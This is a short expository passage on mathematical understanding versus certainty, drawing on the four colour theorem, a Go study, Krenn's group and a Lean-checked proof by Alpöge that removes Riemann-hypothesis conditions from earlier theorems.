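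Gonthier's work made the theorem more certain, but it did not give mathematicians a short reason why four colours are enough. The Go study suggests a way to tell understanding from certainty, which is to see whether people can handle unfamiliar cases. Players who had only memorised a program's moves would have been lost as soon as an opponent did something unexpected. Similarly, someone who understands a proof can say what would happen if the problem changed a little, or use its method elsewhere. Krenn's group showed this kind of understanding when they extended Melvin's trick by hand to cases the program had never tried.

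Knowing that a proof is correct can be very useful even when no one understands it. For more than a century, mathematicians had been proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Once Lean specialists had confirmed Alpöge's proof, mathematicians could drop that condition from all of them before anyone understood the proof. To use its ideas on a different problem, they needed something more like Rubinstein's account of the core argument.
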